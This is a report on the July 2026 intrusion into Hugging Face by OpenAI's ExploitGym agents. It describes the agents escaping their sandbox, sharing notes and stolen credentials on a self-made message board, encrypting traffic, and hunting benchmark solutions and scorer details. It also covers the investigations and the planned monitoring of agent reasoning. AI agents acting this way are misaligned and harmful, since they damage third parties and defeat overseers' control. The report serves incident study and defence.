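Emma's insurer could decide what to record before its agents ran, but Hugging Face had to find out afterwards what somebody else's agents had done on its servers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires AI agents to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep each agent alone in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, but many of them got onto the internet, exchanged notes, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to cheat on the test. No person directed the individual steps, so investigators had to work from records.

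### Records in several hands

No company had all of them:

| Record | Where it was | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning | OpenAI | What each agent tried, and the reasons it gave |
| The agents' message board | OpenAI | What the agents wrote and passed to each other |
| Network and account logs | OpenAI | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
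| Logs on a rented sandbox | A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Commands the agents ran there on the way to Hugging Face |
| Files in an online storage account | A user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 | Credentials and other material the agents had stored |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on Hugging Face's servers |

OpenAI's agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. They began to leave notes for each other there, using it as a message board, which OpenAI had not planned.

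The agents also took over a sandbox that one of Modal's customers had rented, and used it as a base. According to OpenAI, Modal has confirmed that its own platform was intact. The logs Hugging Face later recovered came from the customer's sandbox, not from Modal.

### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which describes about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 actions, an average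 of just under three per cluster.

Most of this came from the attackers' side. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the rented sandbox. It linked the entries to individual commands and evaluation submissions, then compared them with its own platform logs, which came mainly from the machines that process uploaded datasets, the containers its software runs in, and the site's API.

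The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decode most of it. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

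Reconstructing the intrusion by hand would have been impractical, according to timeline extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, because most of the 17,600 actions led nowhere and the few that succeeded were hidden among them.

Comparing the two sets of logs filled gaps and helped confirm what the agents did. The agents had full control of the rented sandbox, so its logs would be weak evidence on their own. Hugging Face's platform logs came from different machines, so an action recorded in both sets is much harder to doubt. Many failed attempts would have left no trace at Hugging Face, and the sandbox's logs may be the only evidence of them.

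The total is also a minimum, since Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. The first recovered entry is from about six hours before OpenAI says an agent first ran code in the rented sandbox. The entries from those six hours may be failed attempts.

The reconstruction helped Hugging Face conclude that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets. The extracts from skybrian-links describe this content as solutions to the test's challenges. In the version that Schneier on Security quotes, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions. The quotations evidently come from different versions of the same web page, so anyone who cites it should save a copy.

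### Two investigations of one attack

For several days, the two companies investigated the same events without knowing it:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | Takes Artifactory offline after an outage, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break in; Hugging Face locks them out on the 13th | Does not connect its tests to Hugging Face |
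| 16 July | Discloses the breach, with the attacker's model unknown | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | | Traces a new alert to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them |
| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

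OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials (passwords or access keys) in files from the storage account at Organization 1, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, gives the date of OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face as 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

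The credentials gave the two sets of records the shared identifier they had lacked. Hugging Face knew which credentials its attacker had taken but not whose agents had taken them. OpenAI knew its agents had those credentials but didn't realize they came from the breach in the news. OpenAI reports that two other details also matched, since Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

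The server name looks like the more direct lead, since it pointed to OpenAI itself. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it. The companies might have made the connection on 17 July, when OpenAI first wrote, if they had compared lists of server and account names. But OpenAI was writing as a possible victim, so neither side had an obvious reason to compare them.

OpenAI had also missed the significance of earlier signs in its own records. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the board's importance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. This was a reading failure, because somebody had seen the information but it didn't lead to the right decision.

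### One credential, many agents

OpenAI gave many of its agents the same credential for Artifactory. If the server's log records only that credential with each request, investigators would need another record, such as the agents' transcripts, to tell which agent made which request. OpenAI doesn't discuss this problem.

After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests, but this did not give each agent its own identity. The agents' next message board required no login, so its entries carried only names the agents chose for themselves.

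The same problem spread to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Any agent that read the post could act under a real user's name. The next day agents also shared a credential for Hugging Face's own production systems, and agents in separate tests used it. The log for one credential could therefore mix the work of several agents and omit work those agents did with other credentials.

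Names on the board were only somewhat better. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the agents' messages. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an agent that accidentally posted under another's name. On 13 July some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signed messages were a tiny share of the traffic, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

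The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage, but it was an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name referred to the same agent throughout. Once they had a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they found that most names did.

By combining the messages and transcripts, the investigators could follow a credential from one agent to the next. On 9 July, an agent called PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and posted about it. Others began looking for credentials, and the next day an agent called 38148c found some that worked and posted them. The investigators think a third agent, MARB051, had given 38148c the task, because a line in 38148c's reasoning mentions reporting back to MARB051. This link is an inference, so it is less certain than the posts.

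### From one agent to about 700

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The timeline of 27 July more specifically described "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". According to the timeline, each environment started from scratch, but "the agent" rebuilt its tools and carried on.

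A month later, Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the attack looked like the work of one persistent attacker simply because new agents picked up tools and notes that others had left on the board. Hugging Face would have had difficulty seeing this, because much of the activity came through the same rented sandbox.

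The 700 agents counted as taking part include some that joined only briefly, and they did not necessarily all get into Hugging Face's servers. The 17,600 actions also can't be divided by 700 to find how much each agent did, because the action count and the agent count come from different records.

The count rests on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had two main sources:

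- About 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for the board's location in Artifactory.
- More than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agents had split the files into pieces, so these came from about 1.2 million separate entries.

To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that their agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of that activity.

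This is good evidence that the investigators found nearly all the agents on the main board, but weaker evidence about agents that took part without using the board, because the larger set of transcripts was designed to exclude them. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through files on outside services, though the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

Several other limits affect the details:

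- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that held it. The investigators saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting a message, but can't rule it out.
- OpenAI said that rebuilding Artifactory on 6 July had erased the earlier board, although it also reports having preserved the old system's storage. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.
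- Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

About 7% of the transcripts contained some unreliable records of tool calls, although OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens. The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception, but they aren't confident they would have noticed it. Such an error would probably matter more for the accounts of what particular agents did and why than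 for the rough number of agents.

Conclusions about the agents' motives can depend heavily on which records are available. Hugging Face, working from commands and server logs, believed the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. An agent's written reasoning is also only its own account of its motives. But a download of a private dataset looks the same in a server log whatever the agent wanted it for, so Hugging Face could hardly have determined the motives from its own records.

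### The terms of access

The investigators saw far more than outsiders normally do, but the terms of their access are easy to criticise. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report.

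Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators still stand by their findings. They note in the report where OpenAI removed something important, and state that nothing else important to their conclusions is missing. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The second and third visits changed the report considerably, which supports their view that OpenAI wasn't trying to limit them to a convenient sample.

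These are good answers to the charge that OpenAI dictated the result, but they don't let anyone else check it, because the transcripts remain with OpenAI. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators found no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy for comparison. Hugging Face's logs could provide a partial check on the transcripts' record of the attack. The investigators took some technical details from Hugging Face's published timeline, but they don't describe comparing the transcripts with the company's raw logs.

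### What OpenAI plans to record

OpenAI says it is setting a minimum standard for monitoring across its research systems, which will cover the use of accounts and permissions, network traffic, and configuration changes. It is also adding sensors to individual machines to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain extra privileges. Both measures should help connect an agent's actions with their effects on other systems.

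The larger change is that OpenAI now aims to monitor the agents' reasoning in every task where a model can use tools. Previously, it mostly monitored reasoning in its internal coding agents, and much less in research tests like ExploitGym. The monitoring software checks any available reasoning, the tool calls and the order of events for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and it expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

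OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly many agents wrote about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. People who received the 27 June alert understood that agents were using a message board and still let the test continue. The new rule about pausing addresses that mistake more directly than another log would.

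OpenAI is also building tools to find and stop tests by task or type of agent. It doesn't say whether each agent will get its own credential, or how long it will keep the new records. Without separate credentials, investigators might again have to use transcripts to work out which agent made a request.
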